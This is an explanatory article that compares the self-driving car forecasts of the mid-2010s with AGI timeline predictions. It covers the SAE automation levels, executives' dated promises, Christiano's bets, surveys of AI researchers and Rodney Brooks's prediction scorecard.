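# Self-driving car predictions of the mid-2010s as a parallel to AGI timeline optimism

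## What exactly do forecasts of self-driving cars and of AGI predict?

In the mid-2010s, many carmakers, technology companies and public officials forecast that cars able to drive themselves would be common by about 2020, but this did not happen. Robotaxis, hired cars that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, came later and more slowly. By September 2026, the leading American operator, Alphabet's Waymo, ran them in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). People who doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, will arrive soon often cite the episode as a warning about confident dates. Others answer that driving is a poor guide to the rest of AI. Both arguments depend on what the forecasts predicted, which is hard to establish because "self-driving" has meant at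 least three different things, "AGI" has meant even more, and a date can refer to anything from one successful test to a change in how most people live.

### How the field reached 2015

Cars were driving themselves on real roads well before anyone thought of selling self-driving cars. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. The idea began to look practical between 2004 and 2007, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held three races. In the first, through the Mojave Desert, the best vehicle got stuck after about seven miles. Five vehicles finished the 2005 desert race, and six completed the 2007 Urban Challenge, driving among other traffic on the streets of a disused air base. Google started its own project in 2009 with veterans of those teams,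 and in 2012 Brooks rode in one of its cars onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office. Also in 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin using deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns from examples. Recognising what a camera sees had been one of the hard parts of automated driving, and it had suddenly become much easier. Forecasters in 2015 could therefore look back on a decade of quick progress.

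### What "self-driving" means

Forecasters of self-driving cars also had a precise vocabulary available. The engineering body SAE International first published its levels of driving automation in January 2014, and the current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The US Department of Transportation has adopted the same levels (ANSI, 2018). The levels rest on three ideas. The driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it. The fallback is whatever has to happen when the system fails or reaches its limits, such as pulling over. The operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers built the system for, which may restrict place, weather, time of day, speed or type of road.

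| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or brakes in an emergency, at most | Drives | No set limits |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, not both | Does the rest and supervises | Within set limits |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system | Within set limits |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task | May look away, but must take over on request | Within set limits |
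| 4 | Does the whole driving task and the fallback | Nothing | Within set limits |
| 5 | Does the whole driving task and the fallback | Nothing | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

Two trips in Texas show the difference between Level 4 and Level 5. Since 14 October 2026, anyone in San Antonio has been able to download Waymo's app and hail a driverless ride, including to the international airport (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). That is a Level 4 trip because the whole route lies inside the area Waymo serves. Suppose the passenger instead wants to go to a ranch three hours to the west, at night, in the rain, over county roads that no robotaxi company has prepared for. An ordinary driver could make that trip, and so could a Level 5 car, but a Level 4 car restricted to the city could not. Even a Level 5 car may pull over and wait on a flooded road or in a white-out, as a human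 driver might. Brooks (2026) observed in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that no company was yet claiming Level 5.

A forecast such as "Level 4 by 2020" leaves out the part that could turn out false unless it names a domain, meaning the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, since the definition doesn't require the domain to be large or difficult. Nearly all the difficulty is in the domain, so robotaxi companies expand by area, usually after mapping the streets in detail. In October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Manufacturers also assign the level themselves, based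 on what they designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively settle which level a system meets.

Most forecasts did not use the SAE levels. They used words like "self-driving", which SAE International advises against because people apply it to a car with no driver present, to a car whose occupants are not driving, and to a car that automates any part of driving. The popular meaning has also changed. When Brooks made dated predictions in January 2018, a self-driving car typically meant a family car that its owner could send anywhere. Today people associate the phrase with a taxi service, which does not fulfil a prediction about the family car.

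### The people behind a driverless car

Most of the mid-2010s forecasts made the strictest version of the promise, a fully autonomous car that needs no human driver during a trip, either on board or remote. Checking whether a car meets that description means looking for human drivers both in the car and at remote sites.

During testing, an employee called a safety driver usually sits in the car and takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers call such a takeover a disengagement. For years California required companies testing on its roads to report their disengagements, and journalists came to rank the companies by miles per disengagement. The measure was rough, since a company could improve its figure either by improving the software or by choosing easier streets. A company can also keep a safety employee in the car after it starts carrying paying customers. Tesla's service in Austin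 opened in 2025 with one in the front passenger seat, and Brooks cites this as a reason not to put it in the same class as Waymo's.

In remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself, and a person elsewhere advises it when it meets a situation it cannot handle. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. If the worker had steered or braked in real time, that would have been remote driving, which does not count as automation. A request for advice does not count as a disengagement, so a fleet could report no disengagements and still depend on remote workers.

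A power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much a driverless car can depend on remote human help. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some asked for human confirmation first, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts three human crews behind the service: customer agents, staff who can send a car commands, and gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. Brooks regards this as less than what Level 4 promised, whereas SAE's own examples of remote assistance involve Level 4 cars. How several old forecasts are scored depends on which of these interpretations is used.

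### What "AGI" and "transformative AI" mean

AGI has no commonly cited standard like the SAE's for self-driving cars. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at least as well as people can, in many different fields. That is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. The review also lists other definitions used by forecasters. Some require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, some require it to set and pursue its own goals, and some focus mainly on whether it can automate AI research. A system might meet one of these definitions years before another. "Most economically valuable work" also leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most", much as "Level 4" leaves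 open which roads a car must handle.

Wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, asking one set of questions about machines that outperform people at every task and another about the "full automation of labor". The median year for even odds was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this 69-year gap to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. This seems doubtful, because respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every occupation, which makes the two medians hard to reconcile. Forecasting websites need questions that can eventually be settled, so they pick narrower and more checkable targets. Sarma and colleagues suspect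 that this alone makes the websites' dates earlier than those of surveys.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Self driving car bets*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) defines it more concretely as AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert would have. By this standard, an AI that could pass for an expert in a laboratory but cost more to run than the expert's salary would not yet qualify.

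### A year and a probability by a year

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. The most familiar form, a single year, is the least informative. "AGI in 2033" could mean the year the speaker thinks most likely, the year by which the chances are even, the earliest year that seems possible, or a target that a company has set its staff. Brooks avoids some of this ambiguity by labelling each date "no earlier than" or "by", which makes it either a lower or an upper bound.

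A probability by a date carries more. In April 2016 Christiano gave a 60% chance that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and in 2023 gave roughly 30% to transformative AI by July 2033. Anyone prepared to do this for many dates ends up with a curve. If T is the moment of arrival, the timeline is the function

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the thing has arrived by time t. It can only stay level or rise as t increases, and it need never reach 1, since the thing may never arrive. The median is the year at which F passes one half. Two people can share a median of 2047 while one of them gives 5% to arrival by 2030 and the other 25%, and for a government deciding what to prepare for this decade the second number matters a great deal more than the median they agree on.

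A flat prediction that something will exist in 2020 is wrong if it doesn't exist that year. A 60% forecast leaves a 40% chance that the event won't happen, so a miss counts against the forecaster but doesn't prove them wrong. Judging such a forecaster properly requires looking at many of their forecasts or comparing their forecast with what others predicted for the same event.

### From a demonstration to widespread use

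The date in a forecast may refer to a demonstration, a working product, a service on sale or widespread use. A demonstration is one success, often under conditions the developers chose. A working product does the job repeatedly without its developers stepping in. A service on sale is one that ordinary customers can buy, and widespread use means that a large share of the people who could use it do. Careful forecasters give separate dates for different stages. Brooks, for example, predicted that a robot able to find its way around almost any American home would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, available as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and available as an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

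Even these categories have unclear boundaries. In early September 2026, Waymo was gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up, as Compton reported. The general public in San Diego and Tampa had to wait until October. Whether the service was "on sale" in September is debatable. Widespread use is easier to rule out. According to state data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record of about 51,000 a day. California has some 39 million people, so that is one ride a day for roughly every 760 people.

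The forecast "driverless taxis by July 2023" was right if it meant that the public could buy rides, because Waymo was carrying passengers in Phoenix. Christiano had bet that the taxis would be in ten cities by that month, and he lost about a dozen bets. The forecast was far off if it meant that most people would get around this way.

Sarma and colleagues give a similar example for AGI. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be correct, because the computer scientist is predicting when the first system will have the ability and the economist is predicting when such systems will be used across the economy. If both are correct, anyone who reads the 2030 prediction as a forecast about jobs will expect the effect 15 years too early.

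The length of that gap is disputed. Productivity rose across whole sectors only two to four decades after American factories began to adopt electricity, and Brooks thinks technologies that reshape the economy have generally needed more than 50 years of deployment at scale. Sarma and colleagues are less sure that AI will follow this pattern. Software can reach users almost at once over the internet (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), and, unlike electric motors, a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

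## What was predicted for 2020, by whom, and on what evidence?

The forecasts of the mid-2010s ranged from a single demonstration drive to most of a taxi company's trips, but their dates clustered within a year or two of 2020. Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that tracked such statements, lists 26 made from September 2012 to October 2017. Of the 15 made in 2015 or later, 13 were for a year from 2018 to 2021. The 11 earlier forecasts were more spread out, and seven were for 2022 or later. Speakers typically looked about ten years ahead before 2015, but only three to five years ahead by 2016.

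In July 2018 the consultancy BDO averaged the industry's predictions. According to Workplace Insight's *Driverless vehicles will be on our roads within three years* (2018), the average was 11 June 2021 for carmakers and 14 March 2020 for ride-hailing firms and technology suppliers. Such averages combine forecasts of different capabilities. For 2020, Toyota was aiming for a car that could drive itself on highways, while Nissan, according to Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*, was aiming for one that could handle city junctions and heavy traffic.

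The speakers also differed in how much they committed themselves. Ford said what it would build, while Johann Jungwirth, who ran digital strategy at Volkswagen, expected somebody to have a self-driving car on the market by 2019 but did not claim that it would be Volkswagen. A company that names its own product and a date has made a commitment, at least loosely, because customers and shareholders can hold it to the date. A speaker risks little by being wrong about the whole industry, and people set goals knowing they may miss them.

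Several of the statements survive in the speaker's own words. Chris Urmson, in *How a driverless car sees the road*, spoke as director of Google's project at the 2015 TED conference. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprints Ford's whole press release. Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, interviewed Tesla's chief executive, and Inverse and CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* quote Musk's later announcements. For Baidu, Lyft and two press forecasts the record is second-hand, from retrospectives by Gizmodo Australia and in Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*

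| Speaker | Date made | Claim | Target | Kind of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google | Early 2015 | Team "committed" to his 11-year-old son not getting a driving licence in four and a half years | About 2019 | Hope, put as a joke | Urmson |
| *The Observer* | 2015 | "From 2020 you will become a permanent back-seat driver" | 2020 | Headline | Autocar |
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Baidu will be selling driverless cars to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Commitment | Gizmodo Australia |
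| Anthony Foxx, US Transportation Secretary | September 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world | 2025 | Expectation about the industry | Driverless Future |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Expectation about own product | Korosec |
| Andrew Ng, Baidu | January 2016 | Large numbers on the road in three years, mass production in full swing by 2021 | 2019 and 2021 | Expectation about the industry | Driverless Future |
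| Johann Jungwirth, Volkswagen | April 2016 | First self-driving cars on the market, from an unnamed maker | 2019 | Expectation about the industry | Driverless Future |
| Harald Krüger, BMW | May 2016 | BMW will launch a self-driving electric car, the iNext | 2021 | Commitment | Driverless Future |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation" | 2021 | Commitment, worded as "intent" | Electrek |
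| nuTonomy, a start-up | August 2016 | Self-driving taxis on sale in Singapore, then in ten cities | 2018 and 2020 | Commitment, then a goal | Driverless Future |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | "the majority" of Lyft trips in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Expectation about own service | Gizmodo Australia |
| *Business Insider* | 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Headline | Gizmodo Australia |
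| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | Demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | End of 2017 | Goal | Inverse |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | October 2017 | "no more than four years to have fully autonomous cars on the road" | 2021 | Expectation about the industry | Driverless Future |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Expectation about own product | CBS News |

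### Musk's dates

Musk gave more dates than anyone else, and for a while the predicted wait shrank quickly. In October 2014 Musk said that a car whose owner could fall asleep and wake up at the destination was five or six years away, with two or three more years for regulators. The estimate was three years in the autumn of 2015 and two years by that December. Electrek (2015) quotes an October 2015 talk in which Musk suggested that forecasts "coming closer in" each year are a way to measure acceleration, since AI has no other quantitative measure. That works only if the forecaster is responding to something other than mood, and Musk named no such quantity.

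Later retellings of the December 2015 forecast tend to leave out its conditions. Musk called the target "level 4", which on the 0-to-4 scale then used by the US road safety agency was the top level and meant driving for an entire trip. Level 4 on the SAE scale, by contrast, allows limits on place and weather. Musk also required the car to have fewer accidents than a person, and allowed one more year for regulators to approve it, or five or more in some places. His two-year forecast was therefore for when the car would be technically ready. Until it was legal, its software would run in "shadow mode", recording what it would have done while a human drove.

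By June 2016 Musk considered autonomous driving "basically a solved problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Musk’s Future* (2016). He called city driving at 30 to 40 miles an hour "a little dodgy", which is a large exception for a car meant to go anywhere. He expected complete autonomy in less than two years and thought regulators would take at least another year. According to the article's introduction, he predicted that most cars would be driverless in three years, but his quoted remarks cover only when the technology and permits would be ready and give no share of cars.

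The coast-to-coast drive was also reported more firmly than Musk had stated it. In October 2016 he told reporters, "I feel pretty good about this goal." Fehrenbacher (2016), reporting the same announcement, wrote that Tesla expected a car could make the trip by the end of 2017, but included Musk's warning that validating the software and winning approval would "take us some time". Tesla's commitment that day was to equip every new car with the cameras and computer that Musk believed full autonomy needed.

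Musk made the firmest forecast in April 2019, although other companies were by then pushing their dates back. Creative Loafing Charlotte quotes him more fully, as expecting more than a million robotaxis "next year for sure", though not in every jurisdiction. He conceded at the same event, "Sometimes I am not on time." It is unclear what would have fulfilled the forecast. Fortune (2019) described a million Teslas with the technology ready for the day the company switched the feature on, which is a much weaker claim than a million taxis carrying passengers.

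### What the other companies promised

Ford first made a prediction about the industry, then a commitment of its own. In February 2015 its chief executive, Mark Fields, estimated that fully autonomous cars would be on the market within five years, but he was reluctant to say that Ford would make one. Eighteen months later he announced that Ford would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021.

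Ford said it was promising a robotaxi, but a reader who saw only "fully autonomous car" in a headline could easily have pictured a family car. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that ride-hailing or ride-sharing fleets would get the car first and consumers later. Quartz, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, added that it would drive itself only in parts of major cities where Ford could keep very detailed three-dimensional street maps up to date. A copy of Ford's web page *Looking Further* also limits the car to "geo-fenced areas".

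Nissan probably made the boldest commitment. In August 2013, Nissan executive Andy Palmer said that by 2020 the company would sell consumers fully autonomous vehicles that would drive in urban traffic and, unlike Google's cars, would not need detailed 3D maps. This commitment ruled out nearly all the restrictions that later robotaxis have depended on.

BMW planned a robotic taxi fleet as well as the iNext, working with Intel and the Israeli camera firm Mobileye, according to MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*. General Motors had aimed to open a fully driverless service in San Francisco by the end of 2019, but Emerj quotes Dan Ammann, who ran GM's subsidiary Cruise, moving that date back. Google's plans were vaguer. The goal of its project was a car that could take anyone from A to B at the push of a button, according to Waymo's *Scenes from the street,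 June 2015* (2015), and Korosec reported only that Google hoped to commercialise its technology by 2020.

Zimmer made the most ambitious forecast, that most Lyft rides would be driverless within five years. Lyft had no driverless rides in 2016. For him to be right, someone had to finish the technology, build the cars in large numbers and get them approved in most of Lyft's cities, all in the time Ford allowed for a first model.

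### Headlines and lost qualifications

Urmson's remark about the driving licence is among the most quoted of these predictions, but it is barely a prediction. Urmson had just asked aloud how soon Google could bring the technology out and answered that "it's hard to say because it's a really complicated problem". Urmson then showed a photograph of two sons and did some arithmetic about the elder one's age, and the audience laughed. A report carried by MyJoyOnline presented this as Urmson's motivation for ensuring that the technology is "standard on roads within five years", which Urmson had not said. Still, a project director who thought 2019 absurd probably would not have made the joke.

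*Business Insider*'s forecast of 10 million self-driving cars has also been quoted without its qualification. As Gizmodo Australia points out, the story said that not all of the 10 million would be fully autonomous, and that cars needing no interaction from a driver would appear only in 2019. Whether the forecast failed depends on how much automation a car needed to be counted. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes the headline without that detail, next to the "permanent backseat driver" line, as an example of overconfidence about AI. Mitchell attributes that line to *The Guardian*, but Autocar attributes it to *The Observer*, then *The Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper.

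The public record overstates what some of the speakers claimed, but Ford's press release, Nissan's plan for 2020 and Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis were already bold as originally stated.

### Brooks's list of twenty

Rodney Brooks often shows a slide with twenty of these forecasts. In his 2026 scorecard he describes them as predictions by major executives from 2017, but that is the year he copied them down. The slide is a snapshot of a web page on 27 March 2017 and gives the year of each prediction in brackets (Brooks, 2020, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*). The Daimler chairman's prediction that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, for instance, dates from 2014. Eighteen of the twenty forecasts had target years up to 2025, and by Brooks's scoring all eighteen failed.

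The web page was probably Driverless Future's, which has the same Daimler forecast. If so, the twenty predictions mix commitments such as Ford's with Jungwirth's guess about other firms and Toyota's plan for a car that drives itself on highways. Whoever compiled the list also chose predictions with dates, which left out people who thought the timing too uncertain to predict. That none of the eighteen came true is strong evidence that executives who publicly named a year named one too early, but much weaker evidence about what engineers in general believed.

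The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes Brooks as saying that the hubris about self-driving cars at the start of 2018 was "at a similar level" to that in 2023 about ChatGPT as a step towards imminent AGI.

### The evidence the forecasters had

Perception had improved quickly, as the recordings Urmson showed made clear. In 2009 Google's software had a roughly geometric picture of a highway, with the positions of the car and the other vehicles. By 2015 it could recognise a police car by its flashing lights, treat a school bus differently from a lorry, interpret a cyclist's raised arm and predict where each road user would go next. In one clip its laser sensor detected a cyclist running a red light before the cyclist appeared on camera. In another the car slowed down for a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck in circles.

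Computing hardware was improving as well. Fortune (2015) reported from an Nvidia conference that the company's new chip could do in a day and a half what had taken its predecessor five days. Tesla's October 2016 cars went from one camera to eight and had 40 times the computing power of the previous model. These figures measure what goes into a self-driving system, not how often it makes a dangerous mistake, and the announcements included no trend for such mistakes.

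Demonstrations also served as evidence. In March 2015, a car built by the parts supplier Delphi drove 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York, according to the University of Maryland. Ford showed a car driving in snow and tested another in complete darkness. Google's team first set itself two targets, 100,000 miles on public roads and 1,000 miles of especially difficult roads, and met both in about a year and a half. In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, a member of the project says that meeting them "told us we actually had technology that could work".

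In a 2013 trial, Google lent cars to 100 employees from outside the project, who had to keep watching the road because the software could still fail. One of them turned round at 65 miles an hour to get a laptop and cable out of a bag and charge a phone. Urmson concluded that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves, so improving driver assistance step by step was the wrong way to reach a self-driving car. Ford's technical chief, Raj Nair, gave a similar reason for going straight to Level 4. The argument is a good one, but it made the forecasts matter more, because a company that skips the intermediate products has little to sell until its cars can do without a driver altogether.

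Forecasters knew the difference between a demonstration and a product. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," Musk told Korosec in the same interview in which he promised full autonomy in two years. He was talking about George Hotz, a hacker who had built a self-driving car in a garage in about a month. Musk had turned down a bet on whether Hotz's system could keep its lane for the length of one Californian interstate, because he suspected that Hotz could make it work on one stretch but not on every road, all the time. He estimated that a system that worked everywhere would take "thousands of people for two years", but gave no calculation for the figure in the interview.

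Test mileage was the most quantitative evidence, and it was thinner than it sounded. Google's cars had driven over three quarters of a million miles by about the time of the TED talk, according to eSpeakers' *Chris Urmson*, and its simulators added three million a day. Urmson also gave a standard to compare this with. American drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once in 100,000 miles, and a self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 a mile. To match people it can therefore afford one such mistake in

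100,000 miles × 1,000 decisions per mile = 10⁸ decisions.

Over 750,000 miles, human drivers would make seven or eight mistakes of this kind, which is enough for a rough comparison if nobody in the test car had ever intervened. But that distance provides almost no evidence about deaths. Americans drove about three trillion miles a year and had 33,000 road deaths, the figure Urmson used. That is about one death every 90 million miles, more than a hundred times the distance Google's cars had covered. Simulated miles help measure the risk of death only to the extent that the simulator includes the situations that kill people. Musk accepted the general point, saying in December 2015 that "the data is not yet there" and six months later that regulators would want billions of miles.

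### The money

Companies backed the forecasts with large sums. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 for about $1 billion, according to press reports. Ford invested $75 million in Velodyne, a maker of laser sensors, that August, and $1 billion in the start-up Argo AI the following year. In March 2017 Intel agreed to pay about $15.3 billion for Mobileye. Three months later Intel, which by then had a considerable interest in public confidence in driverless vehicles, published a forecast that they would support an industry worth $7 trillion a year by 2050.

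Spending on this scale shows that boards took the technology seriously, but not that they believed the dates. The price of Mobileye was about a fifth of one per cent of a single year's revenue in the industry Intel imagined, so a buyer who saw only a modest chance of driverless cars even by 2035 might still have thought it cheap. Mobileye also had a working business in driver-assistance chips that would keep making money if full autonomy came late.

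Carmakers had a defensive motive too. Autocar attributed their enthusiasm to fear of missing out, and quoted Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, on executives who had heard "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs about to be disrupted. When Fields announced Ford's plan, he said that even five years earlier, people would have called anyone who predicted such an announcement from the head of a major American carmaker "crazy or nuts." By August 2016, executives who hadn't given a date looked as if they were falling behind. Electrek observed at the time that Ford's 2021 target was in line with most of the industry. Because the carmakers were watching each other so closely, their estimates were not independent, and their agreement on 2020 or 2021 deserved less weight than the number of companies suggested.

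## Did people who knew the field believe the predictions?

Most of the forecasts for 2020 came from people speaking for companies, so they show little about what engineers and researchers privately thought. Later accounts often ignore this difference and call the experts wildly optimistic. There is little evidence about private opinion, but most of it shows that people close to the technology doubted the dates. At least one prominent doubter then turned out to be too pessimistic.

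### Christiano's bets

Early in 2016 Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen such bets. That April he put the probability at 60%. For someone who believes that figure, the expected profit on a one-dollar bet at even odds is

0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.20.

Christiano says he wanted to put his view on record, not to make money. He also wanted to test a general belief that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident a technology's current limits will last. His estimate was between 50% and 60% by mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018.

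In July 2023, only Phoenix clearly met the terms. San Francisco was arguable, because riders had to get through a waiting list and Waymo did not yet have permission to charge for driverless rides. Cruise served many of its users there only in half the city, and only from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Someone who replied to Christiano listed about eight cities where Cruise was running or planning a service, so even a generous count fell short of ten. A few stricter bets required the cars to cover more than half the commutes in each city, and Christiano thought even Phoenix would probably fail that test.

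Christiano recalls that almost everyone he spoke to in technology companies, universities and the self-driving industry thought 50% was too high. Three people who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy, and people he knew in the field tended to think even 30% was too high. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, and he now believes he gave too little weight to what specialists know about obstacles but find hard to put into words.

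Three engineers are a small sample, and Christiano was recalling their opinions seven years later. Someone looking for people to bet against will also tend to remember those who disagreed. The story doesn't flatter him as a forecaster, which is a reason to believe it, but it also helps his argument that people building AGI expect it sooner than he does, whereas people building self-driving cars expected them later than he did.

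The dozen lost bets all depended on essentially the same event, so they were not a dozen separate mistakes. Christiano's 60% forecast implied a 40% chance of what actually happened. A doubter who had said 20% would have given that outcome an 80% chance, so the result favours the doubter by 0.8/0.4, or two to one. Even a doubter who had been certain would be favoured by only 1/0.4, or 2.5 to one. The result is therefore modest evidence that the insiders judged better.

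Christiano thinks he should have said 30% to 40% given the evidence in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. By 2023 the cars and the rules were good enough for companies to start launching in cities, so the date of the tenth city depended on things nobody could have foreseen in 2016, such as a pandemic that set ride-hailing back. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026. The insiders were right to doubt his deadline of July 2023, but "crazy" looks too strong for a prediction that missed by about three years.

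### Warnings in public

Some specialists publicly doubted the predictions. In March 2016 Mary Cummings, who studied automation at Duke University, told a US Senate committee that self-driving cars were not ready for widespread deployment. That June Steven Shladover, who had worked on automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley, for decades, argued in *Scientific American* that cars would not be able to drive themselves in every situation until about 2075. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said at the Las Vegas consumer electronics show in January 2017 that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to Level 5.

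None of these warnings contradicts the more careful company forecasts. Shladover and Pratt were talking about a car that can go anywhere, while Ford's plan for 2021 was a Level 4 taxi limited to parts of some cities. Cummings was describing the cars of 2016, and a lot can change in five years. The warnings counted most against forecasts of a car that could go anywhere, such as Musk's.

### What machine-learning researchers expected

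A larger sample comes from machine learning, the field whose progress had made the 2020 dates look plausible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at either of the field's two leading conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016, shortly before Ford announced its plan.

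For one question, survey respondents estimated when the job of truck driver would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, while others gave the probability for preset years. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%, which was 2027.

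Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10.2 years from 2016, close to the 10.6 years from those who had studied in North America. The median for those who had studied in Europe was 13.2 years. The agreement between the Asian and North American groups was unusual, since they were ten years apart on retail sales staff and nearly ten on surgeons.

A median of 2027 is six or seven years later than the dates most executives were giving. The average curve must also have been below 50% in 2020 and in July 2023, so machine-learning researchers as a group thought truck driving would probably still need people in 2023. This agrees only loosely with Christiano's account because the two events differ. A machine that replaces truck drivers has to handle whatever roads and weather they handle, which is much harder than running a taxi in ten cities. But the survey question was only about whether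 such a machine could be built, while Christiano's bet required companies to have opened for business.

The respondents were not specialists in driving either. They were surveyed because they had published on machine learning, and 82% worked in universities. Their answers also depended on how the survey worded the question. Those asked for a probability for a set year consistently implied later dates than those asked to name a year, and Grace and colleagues averaged the two. The median could easily have been a few years earlier or later.

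The survey team repeated the question in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents in both later rounds expected truck driving to be automated later than the 2016 respondents had, although the 2023 group expected it sooner than the 2022 group did. Of 18 narrower tasks for which the team compared forecasts with those from 2016, 15 had moved later and three earlier.

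Those shifts suggest that machine-learning researchers in 2016 were somewhat too optimistic about the near future in general, with driving as one example among many. Their forecast for machines that beat people at every task hardly changed, going from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 one. Their forecast for truck driving is hard to call wild, since the date they gave has not passed yet.

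Respondents to the 2016 survey may have made a bigger mistake in ranking the jobs. Of the four occupations in the survey, they rated truck driving as one of the two easiest to automate, close to retail sales and more than 65 years ahead of AI research in every region. Christiano, by contrast, thinks driving could easily be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, because people evolved to be very good at seeing and reacting quickly. Someone who thinks driving is simple will expect it to be automated early, and will probably be surprised by how long the last part of automating it takes.

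### Scoring a sceptic

Rodney Brooks was among the most prominent doubters, and unlike most of them he gave dates. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) started from his observation that, with many technologies, people underestimate how long adoption takes after a first demonstration. Brooks (2020) explains that he wanted the dates to temper expectations, including the fear that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. He promised to review his predictions every January until 2050 and has kept that promise so far.

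| Brooks's prediction for the US | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Held, by Brooks's definition of driverless |
| A freeway lane where driverless cars communicate and drive close together | Not before 2024 | Held |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | Not before 2025 | Held |
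| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | Very likely to hold |
| A driverless taxi in a major city with free choice of stops, even within a limited area | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this by the end of 2024 |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to parking and human drivers | Between 2027 and 2031 | Start date nearly safe, end date doubtful |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | Not before 2035 | Open |

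The table makes Brooks's record look a little better than it is, because a forecaster who wrote "not before 2100" against everything would have a perfect record until something arrived. Nobody has built the special freeway lanes, and few people were trying to. The predictions about taxis are a better test, because companies were spending billions of dollars to get them on the road sooner than he predicted.

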